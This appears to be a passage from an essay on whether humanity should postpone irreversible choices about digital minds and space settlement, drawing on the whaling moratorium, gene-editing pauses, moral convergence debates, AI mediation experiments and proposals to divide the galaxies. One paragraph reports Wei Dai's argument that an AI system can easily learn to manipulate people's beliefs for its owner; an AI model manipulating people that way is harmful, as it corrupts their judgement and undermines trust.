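In Bostrom's models, if research kept making AI safer, the second of these would not last. People in the same situation are willing to launch at about the same level of risk, so some group would eventually reach that level and launch. A permanent delay becomes more likely if safety research stalls, or if each new group finds new reasons to object. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless procrastination, but he worries more about cases where one dominant power or an international body controls the timing.

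Bostrom compares three kinds of pause, and those that are harder to evade tend to be harder to end. A leading company can slow down by itself without any new authority, and its pause is unlikely to become permanent, but it can last only until a competitor catches up. A national moratorium can last longer and is more likely to outlast its purpose, especially if it grows out of a political movement that treats superintelligence as shameful. A tightly enforced global ban would leave nowhere for the work to continue, so he considers it the most likely of the three to become permanent. Short agreements might avoid some of this risk. For example, the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle.

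### How much risk of a permanent ban is acceptable?

In the earlier option-value example, acting at once was worth 28 units, and waiting for a verdict that is right 75% of the time was worth 37. If there is a chance q that people never resume and get nothing, waiting is worth (1 − q) × 37. Once q exceeds 9/37, or about 24%, this is less than 28, so the risk of a permanent ban outweighs the benefit of learning more. If waiting were certain to reveal the truth, people could accept up to a 53% chance of never resuming.

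These limits are stricter than they look, because the risk can accumulate over time. If a postponement has a 1% chance each year of becoming permanent, the cumulative chance passes 24% after about 28 years. At 0.1% a year, it takes about 280 years. A ten-thousand-year reflection would stay under the limit only if the yearly chance were below about one in 36,000, and no political institution has a record that could justify confidence in a chance that low.

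The damage from breaking the wait depends on who breaks it. If they are as likely as anyone else to make a good choice, the result is worth 28 units, the same as acting at once, so trying to wait loses nothing. But those who break an agreement may be the least careful. If the change they make has only a 50% chance of being good, it is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 80, or 10 units, and waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of a breach is below one in three. Adding a 10% chance of a permanent ban lowers that limit to about 20%.

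On the impersonal view, the danger that a postponement of space settlement becomes permanent is far greater than the danger from the delay itself. In an earlier example, postponing radical change for fifty years lost at most one part in 17 million of the future's value. A 1% chance that the postponement never ended would lose one part in a hundred in expectation, about 170,000 times as much.

### A temporary ban that lasted forty years

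In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7 to set all commercial catch limits to zero, starting with the 1985/86 season. Members promised to keep the decision under review and to assess its effects by 1990. The moratorium remains in force, and NOAA Fisheries, the American fisheries agency, still describes it as "a temporary ban" on its page *International Whaling Commission*.

The voting rules help explain why. According to Discover Wildlife's *International Whaling Commission*, binding decisions need a three-quarters majority, and members have been divided roughly equally between supporters and opponents of whaling. Alana Herro's *Another close call for the whaling moratorium* reports that members voted 33 to 32 at a June 2006 meeting that the ban was "no longer necessary". Lifting it would have taken 49 of those 65 votes, or 44 if the required majority was two-thirds, as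 Herro states. This is the blocking minority that Hanson fears, although here it was almost half of the voters. The Maritime Executive's *IWC Member States Block Plans to Restart Commercial Whaling* reports that a later attempt to restart commercial whaling also failed.

The whaling ban has lasted even though, according to Mongabay's *Global moratorium on whaling, a defining moment, turns 40* (2026), the commission has no authority to enforce it. The article also reports that only Japan, Norway and Iceland, which opposed the moratorium, have hunted whales commercially since the late 1980s. Norway killed 414 whales in its 2024 season. Whalers killed about 2.9 million during the twentieth century, or 29,000 a year on average, so a ban that some countries don't follow can still accompany a very large drop in killing.

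It is less clear how much of that change the ban caused. According to Mongabay, whaling was already declining by the 1970s because whales had become scarce and consumers had lost interest. Most countries gave up little by agreeing to stop. A country that gave up cheap digital workers or a claim on the nearest stars would give up far more. The whaling ban is therefore better evidence that a temporary measure can become permanent than that countries will keep to an unenforced one when they are strongly tempted to break it.

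### Gene editing: cures now, inherited changes later

Scientists already recommend something like the two-step strategy for gene editing. Doctors can edit cells in a patient's body without affecting the patient's children, and the Royal Society's *Statement from the Organising Committee of the Third International Summit* (2023) says this can cure diseases that were once incurable. The statement calls heritable editing, which makes changes to embryos that later generations can inherit, "unacceptable at this time".

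By then somebody had already broken the postponement. Genetic Literacy Project's *Ethical issues aside, CRISPR babies are too risky* (2023) notes that the first children with edited genomes had been born more than four years earlier. This did not start a general rush, perhaps partly because the methods were still poor. NPR Illinois (2023) reports that they made too many mistakes for scientists to be confident the children would be healthy. If editing becomes safe and cheap, parents and clinics will have a much stronger reason to go ahead.

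The organisers argued for waiting because researchers had not established that heritable editing was safe and effective, and because society had not concluded its debate. Laboratory work could eventually settle whether editing is safe, but it is hard to say what would count as the end of a debate. Someone who wanted a permanent ban could always point out that people still disagreed.

In May 2025 three scientific and industry societies called for a ten-year moratorium instead. They repeated the call that November in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), after news reports about companies trying to make heritable editing acceptable. The societies rejected claims that "the technology is ready". Both sides appeal to evidence, and without an agreed test or judge, each can say the evidence supports its position.

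### Ways to end a postponement

These cases suggest four ways to decide when a postponement ends. They differ most in what happens when people can't agree.

| Rule | If people can't agree | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| It ends on a fixed date | The change may go ahead | The date comes before the answers, or starts a race |
| It ends unless a vote renews it | The change may go ahead | People tire of it too soon, or renew it out of habit |
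| It ends when evidence meets a set standard | It depends on who judges the evidence | Endless dispute over the standard |
| It ends only if a vote lifts it | The ban continues | A minority can make it permanent |

The 2006 whaling vote shows how much the voting rule matters. Because lifting the ban required a three-quarters majority, the ban survived with the support of only 32 of 65 members. If renewing it had required a simple majority, the same votes would have ended it, though some members might have voted differently if the result had been binding. Conservationists have good reason to prefer the current rule. But when people have postponed a change because they don't yet know whether it is good, a rule that lets a minority keep the ban forever settles the question in advance.

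A fixed end date avoids this, and it also makes procrastination harder, since leaders have to act to prolong the wait. It works best if people agree beforehand on what happens afterwards. A treaty that postponed star settlement until 2100 could also set a deadline for its members to decide how to divide the stars, and a fallback division in case they failed. Without a fallback, the strongest power might prefer to let the talks collapse.

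Evidence is a better guide to when a postponement should end if people can measure what they need to know. Bostrom thinks allowing AGI once it met safety standards might be better in theory than banning it outright, but that sensible standards could be hard to write precisely enough. Engineers could at least test whether a system resists misuse, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a trillion digital lives would be worth living. A rule that required proof of that might never let anyone proceed.

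The majority needed to end a postponement can also fall over time. Members of a treaty might need a three-quarters majority to lift a ban in its first ten years, 60% in the next ten, and a simple majority after that. This would protect the postponement while people were still learning, and gradually take away the minority's power to prolong it. Under such a rule, the 33 votes of 2006 could have ended the whaling ban after twenty years. Many people would have regretted that, and anyone who proposes such a rule for digital minds or the stars has to accept that it might one day permit a change they oppose.

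## Would later reflection reach better answers?

Postponing a decision makes sense only if people will judge better later than they would now. In the earlier option-value example, reflection had value only if it led to the right verdict more than about 65% of the time. Whether any process could be that reliable depends partly on what makes a verdict right.

### What a better answer would be

Suppose people have to decide whether to fill a distant galaxy with happy digital people or leave it wild. If there are moral truths, one choice may be better even if everyone prefers the other. Reflection then succeeds if it brings people closer to the truth.

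If there are no such truths, a better answer might be the one a person would give if she knew the facts and had thought clearly. She might oppose the digital people because she believes programs feel nothing. If she learned that they do feel, and dropped her objection, her new view would be better by her own standards. Her neighbour might learn the same fact and still object, and neither would be mistaken.

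Values may also be plural, meaning that several things are good in themselves, with no common scale for ranking them. A wild galaxy and a populated one might both be good in ways that nobody can compare. Reflection could still correct factual errors and rule out futures that are bad by every standard, but people would still have to choose among the rest.

### The hope of agreement

MacAskill's early hope for the long reflection depended on there being a correct moral view. In an interview that Stocker quotes, he says that if there is one, he hopes very well-informed people with a vast amount of time would converge on it. To explain why they would need the time, he gives the example of Aristotle, who was brilliant and morally serious but thought slavery was justified because it allowed some people to live well.

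Stocker draws a different lesson from Aristotle. If Aristotle defended slavery because his society depended on it, people in a long reflection might defend whatever their own society depended on. They might have become safe and wealthy by creating and destroying trillions of conscious AI systems, and so be slow to conclude that those systems had mattered. This worry is serious if one comfortable society carries out the reflection, but less so if many different societies take part and can criticise one another.

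Stocker's other objection comes from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who thought that real goods can conflict. Athens gave its citizens a broad share in politics and left them fairly free, while Sparta offered discipline and shared military service. No city could have combined the best of both. Classical and Christian ideals have shaped Western culture together for two thousand years, yet Stocker says nobody has managed to build a state on the Classical ideals without violating the Christian ones. He concludes there may be no single answer for a long reflection to discover.

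Even very wise people with more time to reflect could not make Spartan discipline compatible with Athenian freedom, so Berlin's point still holds. But they might agree that both ways of life are worth having. They would then need to work out how the two could exist side by side, which is a different task from finding the best society.

### Why MacAskill now expects less agreement

MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that people would probably not converge, even in reasonably good conditions. For convergence in their sense, most people with power would have to reach the same moral view, the view would have to be accurate, and they would have to want to act on it. If each condition had a 60% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be only about 22%.

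The 60% is an illustration. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary for Forethought's newsletter, MacAskill calls such convergence "pretty unlikely" without giving a probability. He estimates that the future, if humanity survives, will on average achieve 5–10% of its potential value, up from below 1% in his 2022 book. He became more hopeful mainly because people who disagree might still make good bargains.

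People today agree mostly on things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as health and wealth. Once everyone has plenty of both, their aims may diverge, like the train lines in Scott Alexander's comparison, which share a route before they split. Agreement on the familiar gains is therefore weak evidence that people will later agree on radical change.

People also conform under pressure. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president, under intense pressure from the American government, announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. If people had less need to please their neighbours or trading partners, their views might diverge.

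MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to a walk. Two people who set off from the same place are still close together after ten metres, whichever way they go, but perhaps not after a hundred miles. If their directions differ by one degree, the gap between them grows from 17 centimetres at ten metres to 2.8 kilometres at a hundred miles. People who could redesign their own minds might diverge much faster.

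The comparison with walkers assumes that nothing brings people's views closer together as they reflect. Mathematicians with very different temperaments accept the same theorems because the proofs are hard to reject. If moral arguments can be equally compelling, people who start with very different moral views might still come to agree.

Past moral progress gives some hope that later reflection would reach better answers, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think the evidence is weak. Liberal values may have spread because they suited industrial economies, or because the countries that held them won wars. Many reforms happened because mistreated people organised and protested. Chickens cannot do this, and humans slaughter about 200 million of them a day. Future engineers could design digital workers who never complain, whatever their lives are like.

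Even if there are moral truths, people might dislike them. Many already believe they should give more to charity but don't, and others would rather not hear the argument for giving more. Greater wealth may not help much. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures, billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of what their $16 trillion would earn at a 5% return.

If there are no moral truths, agreement has to be extremely precise to be of much use. Two people who both decide that only happiness matters would still have to agree on which of countless possible experiences is the happiest and what sort of mind should have it. MacAskill and Moorhouse see no reason why the two people's separate preferences would lead them to the same answer. If value is as easy to lose as *No Easy Eutopia* suggests, a small difference between their answers could make each person's ideal future nearly worthless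 to the other.

### Different fair ways to reflect

People may also disagree with idealised versions of themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that many would find these selves alien and would not want to follow their advice. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has explored this problem in more depth. The main difficulty he raises is that a person can be idealised in many ways, which may not give the same result.

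Suppose Maria is unsure whether uploading her mind would be good for her. She might spend a year with people who have uploaded, grow fond of them, and then read the philosophical objections and find them pedantic. Or she might read the objections first, then spend the year with the same people, looking for signs that her new friends are only imitations. She would have the same information either way and make no obvious mistake, but she would reach opposite conclusions.

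If there is a fact about whether uploads are conscious, one of these conclusions may rest on an error that somebody could eventually find. But if Maria knows all the facts and is deciding only how much she values a bodily life, there is no independent answer by which to judge which year went better. She could choose the method of reflection she trusts most today, but she may be as torn about methods as she is about uploading. Or she could ask which method her ideal self would choose, but different methods may lead to different ideal selves, so she would first have to choose a method.

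Giving Maria more information doesn't clearly solve the problem. A being who understood everything relevant might have a mind so much larger than hers that she couldn't follow its reasons. If it told her to give up everything she now loves, she couldn't tell whether it understood more than she did or had just become something else.

Partial agreement between different courses of reflection could still be useful. Suppose Maria's reflection has ten stages, and she could reasonably carry out each in two ways, which makes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible courses. If 1,000 of them lead her to reject a future in which digital workers suffer, she has a good reason to reject it now. If they split evenly on uploading, more reflection of the same kind may never settle the matter, and she will have to decide for herself what sort of person to become.

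This makes reflection more useful for avoiding terrible futures than for choosing between attractive ones. A government that waited for all 1,024 versions of Maria to agree about uploading would wait forever.

### Could AI do the thinking?

Defenders of a shorter reflection expect AI to do much of the work. Wei Dai is less hopeful. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), he argues that a good long-term future depends on answering many philosophical questions that people find very hard. He lists five ways in which this might happen:

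- People solve the important problems first and program the answers into AI.
- They come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematics, and program that into AI.
- AI systems learn to do philosophy from humans, or by simulating them.
- Everyone stops technological progress before space settlement and reflects for thousands or millions of years.
- AI systems obey and protect their users, and enough of those users eventually work out the answers.

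Dai thinks something would probably go wrong with any of these because of competition, human weakness and the difficulty of coordinating. He worries that AI will speed up technology much more than philosophy. Engineers can check whether a program runs, but they have no similar test for a theory of what digital minds deserve. Companies can also earn more from technical ability than from wisdom.

Suppose AI makes technology advance fifty times as fast as it would have without AI, and philosophy only five times as fast. Ten years would then bring 500 years of technology and 50 years of philosophy. If people then stopped advancing technology and postponed the decisions it had made possible, philosophy would need another 90 years to catch up. Dai's argument therefore gives a reason to defer, since people would otherwise face the decisions long before they were ready. But it also suggests that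 the wait might have to be long, even with AI's help.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied to Dai that AI might narrow the gap. Humans are good at technology but only just capable of philosophy, so AI may have more room to improve on them in philosophy. He called his intuitions about this fragile and probably wrong. He also thought careful people could ask an AI system to help them understand how values become corrupted before letting it raise questions that might corrupt their own.

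That would not protect people from someone who wanted to corrupt their values. Dai points out that an AI system can easily learn to manipulate people, because its owner only has to check whether they now believe or do what he wants. Training a system to protect them is much harder, because nobody knows how to reliably tell manipulation from a good argument. People who refused to listen to anybody would miss the good arguments too. A long wait could therefore make people's judgement worse if it gave rival groups more time to manipulate them.

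In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog is more optimistic. He sees about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI systems able to find the right answers to important moral questions. Even if they couldn't, he thinks AI systems would probably come closer than humans do. Humans gained some philosophical ability as a by-product of evolving to survive and reproduce, whereas developers could aim for it directly.

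He thinks the most promising method is one that Carl Shulman suggested. Developers would build several AI systems that reason in different ways, such as by giving more or less weight to intuition or simplicity. They would test the systems on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics and forecasting, and then ask the moral questions of those that did best. The blogger admits that a method that predicts the weather well may not help determine what is worth wanting. Two systems with equally good methods could start from different moral intuitions and never agree.

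In another of his proposals, human philosophers would grade the first AI philosophers, which would then grade a better generation, and so on. This relies on people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce. If each round had a 5% chance of rewarding a persuasive mistake, the chance of completing twenty rounds without one would be only 36%. On a Forethought podcast, Moorhouse doubts that this kind of repeated self-evaluation would work well enough. The podcast also covers the risk that graders would reject conclusions that seemed weird to humans, and so lock in something mediocre.

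### Experiments with AI mediators

Researchers have begun to test whether AI can help people agree on ordinary political questions. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested a system they had built in a series of experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people who deliberate rationally in ideal conditions would come to agree.

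Participants, usually in groups of five, first wrote private opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each participant would rank them. The system used these predictions to hold a simulated election and showed the group the leading statements. Participants ranked them and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system then produced revised versions for another vote. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

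In one experiment, the researchers compared the system with trained human mediators, who could earn a bonus for statements that their group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement over the human's 56% of the time. In other groups, they preferred the revised statement to the original 64–68% of the time. People might like a statement more after working on it, so the researchers also tested revisions by a version of the system that had not seen the criticisms. Participants ranked those lower, which suggests that the criticisms improved the statements.

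Group members also agreed more after AI mediation, but not after exchanging opinions without a mediator. The researchers measured agreement as the difference between the shares of a group on each side, so a group of five that moves from a 3–2 split to a 4–1 split rises from 20 points to 60.

The finding most relevant to a long reflection is that separate groups in a representative online citizens' assembly in Britain tended to move in the same direction on controversial issues. The researchers concluded that bias in the AI mediator had not caused this. People may have found the same reasons convincing, but they all lived in one country and used the same mediator, so they had much more in common than people from societies as different as Sparta and Athens.

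AI can apparently make disagreement more civil without reducing it. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised trial in which one person in each divisive online conversation had an AI assistant that suggested how to word messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let political opponents speak. The assistant did not change their policy positions.

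Researchers have since asked whether a mediator that looks for agreement distorts what people think. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) note that the Habermas Machine at first weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but gave minorities too much weight once it had received the criticisms. Designers can adjust this by changing how the system counts the predicted votes, but they then have to decide how much a minority should count, which people also disagree about.

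Some critics object to seeking consensus at all. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argued in 2025 that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation in which people think for themselves. A bland statement might win because it leaves out the point everyone disagrees about. This would do little harm in a town meeting, but a treaty on digital minds would be useless if it didn't address whether they can suffer.

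A mediator can combine thousands of opinions, but people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. To address this, *Habermolt* (2026) proposes letting AI representatives deliberate on their behalf. That would save a great deal of time, but the representatives might reach an agreement that the people they represent would not accept, because those people had missed the arguments that led to it.

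These experiments are fairly good evidence that AI can help small groups find wording they like, but much weaker evidence about whether reflection would give good answers on the far future. The participants spent about an hour on three familiar questions and answered the final survey immediately afterwards. Their agreement also doesn't show that they were right, since five people can easily talk one another into a mistake. Even ordinary questions can take much longer than an hour to settle. Tessler and colleagues recount that public consultation on how to allocate donated kidneys in the United States took twenty years and ended in a formula that weighs ten variables. Patients could at least explain what was wrong with the old system, but nobody can consult people who might exist in a million years.

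### Bargaining instead of agreeing

MacAskill and Moorhouse think the most likely route to a very good future is for some people to reach the right moral view and then trade with everyone else. Suppose Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob hates litter. Bob can agree to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both will think the world has improved. On a larger scale, a minority that cared about digital minds could offer an indifferent majority something in return for treating those minds well, and the majority might have to give up very little to do so.

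Trade works best when people want different things. One group may want planets like Earth while another doesn't care where it lives, or one may want benefits now while another is happy to wait. Superintelligent AI could help by finding suitable bargains and making contracts that nobody could break. Groups that want the same resources for incompatible purposes have less to offer each other. If Annie and Bob each want to devote every galaxy to worshipping their own god, neither gains much from a compromise, even though their values look very similar.

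Conflicts of that kind may become more common as people get richer. Someone who has all the comfort they can use may start collecting galaxies and always want more. MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly guess that if one person in a thousand wanted to do good on a cosmic scale, such people would make up about one in a hundred of those whose wants had no limit. Those wanting to do good would then get about 1% of what they hoped for, unless they could combine their aims with other people's.

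Threats are another danger. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she could threaten to mistreat billions of them unless he gave her his resources. Suppose people use just 1% of all resources to carry out threats, and each unit used this way does a hundred times as much harm as it could have done good. The other 99% would then produce 99 units of good against 100 units of harm, making the future slightly worse than nothing.

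What bargaining could achieve depends on how the right moral view measures value. The table simplifies MacAskill and Moorhouse's conclusions about whether trade would lead to a future at least half as good as the best feasible one.

| If the right view puts... | Some threats carried out | Threats prevented |
|---|---|---|
| A ceiling on value, after subtracting bad from good | Likely, unless bad things weigh much more than good ones | Likely |
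| Separate totals for good and bad, with a ceiling on the good | Unlikely | Likely |
| No ceiling on value | Unlikely in most cases | Unlikely in most cases |

Bargaining also requires many people to have power. If a few rulers control everything, there may be nobody to represent the right view. A majority could also ban what a minority values most, instead of trading with them. MacAskill gives the example of psychedelic drugs, which most rich countries have made illegal, although someone who cares only about pleasure might consider them among the best things money can buy.

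### Sharing out the future

If people are never going to agree, they could divide the future between them instead of waiting for a common answer. Many aims need only modest resources. In their 2020 paper on superintelligence, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn proposed that society should satisfy an aim when doing so would take a tiny fraction of all resources and the only real objection is that it would use them. A comfortable life for everyone who wants to stay human would qualify.

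Suppose 90% of people want familiar lives and would be completely satisfied with the Milky Way. The other 10% want as many happy digital people as possible, so their success is proportional to the number of galaxies they receive. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach.

| Arrangement | Share of its ideal the 90% gets | Share of its ideal the 10% gets |
|---|---|---|
| The majority bans digital people everywhere | 100% | About 0% |
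| A lottery, weighted by numbers, gives one side everything | 90% on average | 10% on average |
| Each side gets galaxies in proportion to its numbers | 100% | 10% |
| The majority keeps the Milky Way and the minority gets the rest | 100% | More than 99.99% |

The last arrangement, based on an example of MacAskill and Moorhouse's, gives both sides nearly everything they want without either persuading the other. It would work less well if a second expanding group wanted to fill the galaxies with wise minds and had no interest in happiness. If the two expanding groups split the galaxies equally, each would get half of its ideal. Both would do better by filling all the galaxies with minds that were happy and wise, if each group thought this outcome more than half as good as its own ideal.

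Great wealth could also make people less inclined to fight over their shares. The engineer Eric Drexler uses the word "Paretotopia" for a future in which nearly everyone gains so much that they would rather cooperate than compete. Suppose a group values each doubling of its resources equally, and AI will make the world a million times richer. Having everything would be worth about 20 doublings, and having half about 19. The group should gamble on taking everything only if its chance of winning is better than 95%, assuming that losing would leave it no worse off than today. If the world became only four times richer, a chance of just over 50% would be enough.

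This reasoning doesn't apply to groups that want resources without limit. For them, half is always worth half, however rich the world becomes.

A more basic objection is that many people care about what happens outside their own territory. Suppose the majority values its galaxy at 100 units but sees a 10% chance that the digital people elsewhere will suffer terribly, which it would count as a loss of 2,000. The expected loss is 200, so the agreement looks worse than nothing. If inspectors could reduce the chance to 1%, the expected loss would fall to 20, and the minority might be able to offer something to make up for it. The agreement would then depend on the inspectors and have all the same enforcement problems as a postponement.

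Some disagreements should not be settled by giving each side a share. Almost nobody now thinks that permanently dividing America into slave states and free states would have been a fair answer to slavery. When people are unsure which of two good futures is better, they can divide the galaxies between the two and get most of both. But if one of the futures might be an atrocity, they have a much stronger reason to wait until they know whether it would be.

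The shares could also change after everyone had agreed on them. Suppose ten billion humans live alongside a million digital citizens whose number doubles every year. The digital citizens would outnumber the humans after about 13 years. Twenty years after that, there would be about a million of them for every human, and a rule that gave each citizen an equal vote and an equal income would leave the humans with almost nothing. An agreement would therefore have to guarantee each group a fixed territory and certain rights. It could also require anyone who creates new minds to provide for them out of their own share. Even then, the humans would depend on far more powerful neighbours to honour the agreement.

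The children of people who chose familiar lives might not want such lives either. A community that kept its young people from leaving would impose its values on them, much as the majority's ban would have imposed the majority's values on the minority. A right to leave would solve part of this problem, though perhaps only for people who knew about the alternatives.

Taking the familiar gains first might make it harder to agree on a division later. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that many people could get most of what they want from a bargain now, because they would be content with comfort and security. Once they are very rich, they may care mainly about wants that have no limit, and be much harder to satisfy. But dividing everything today would lock in the ignorance and unequal power of the people who negotiated the division.

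People could avoid some of this by settling early only the part that requires the fewest resources. They could reserve the solar system for those who want familiar lives, guarantee them a good income and the right to leave, and postpone the decision about everything else. The Milky Way alone has more than a hundred billion stars, so if later generations decided the reserve had been a mistake, they would have given up very little.
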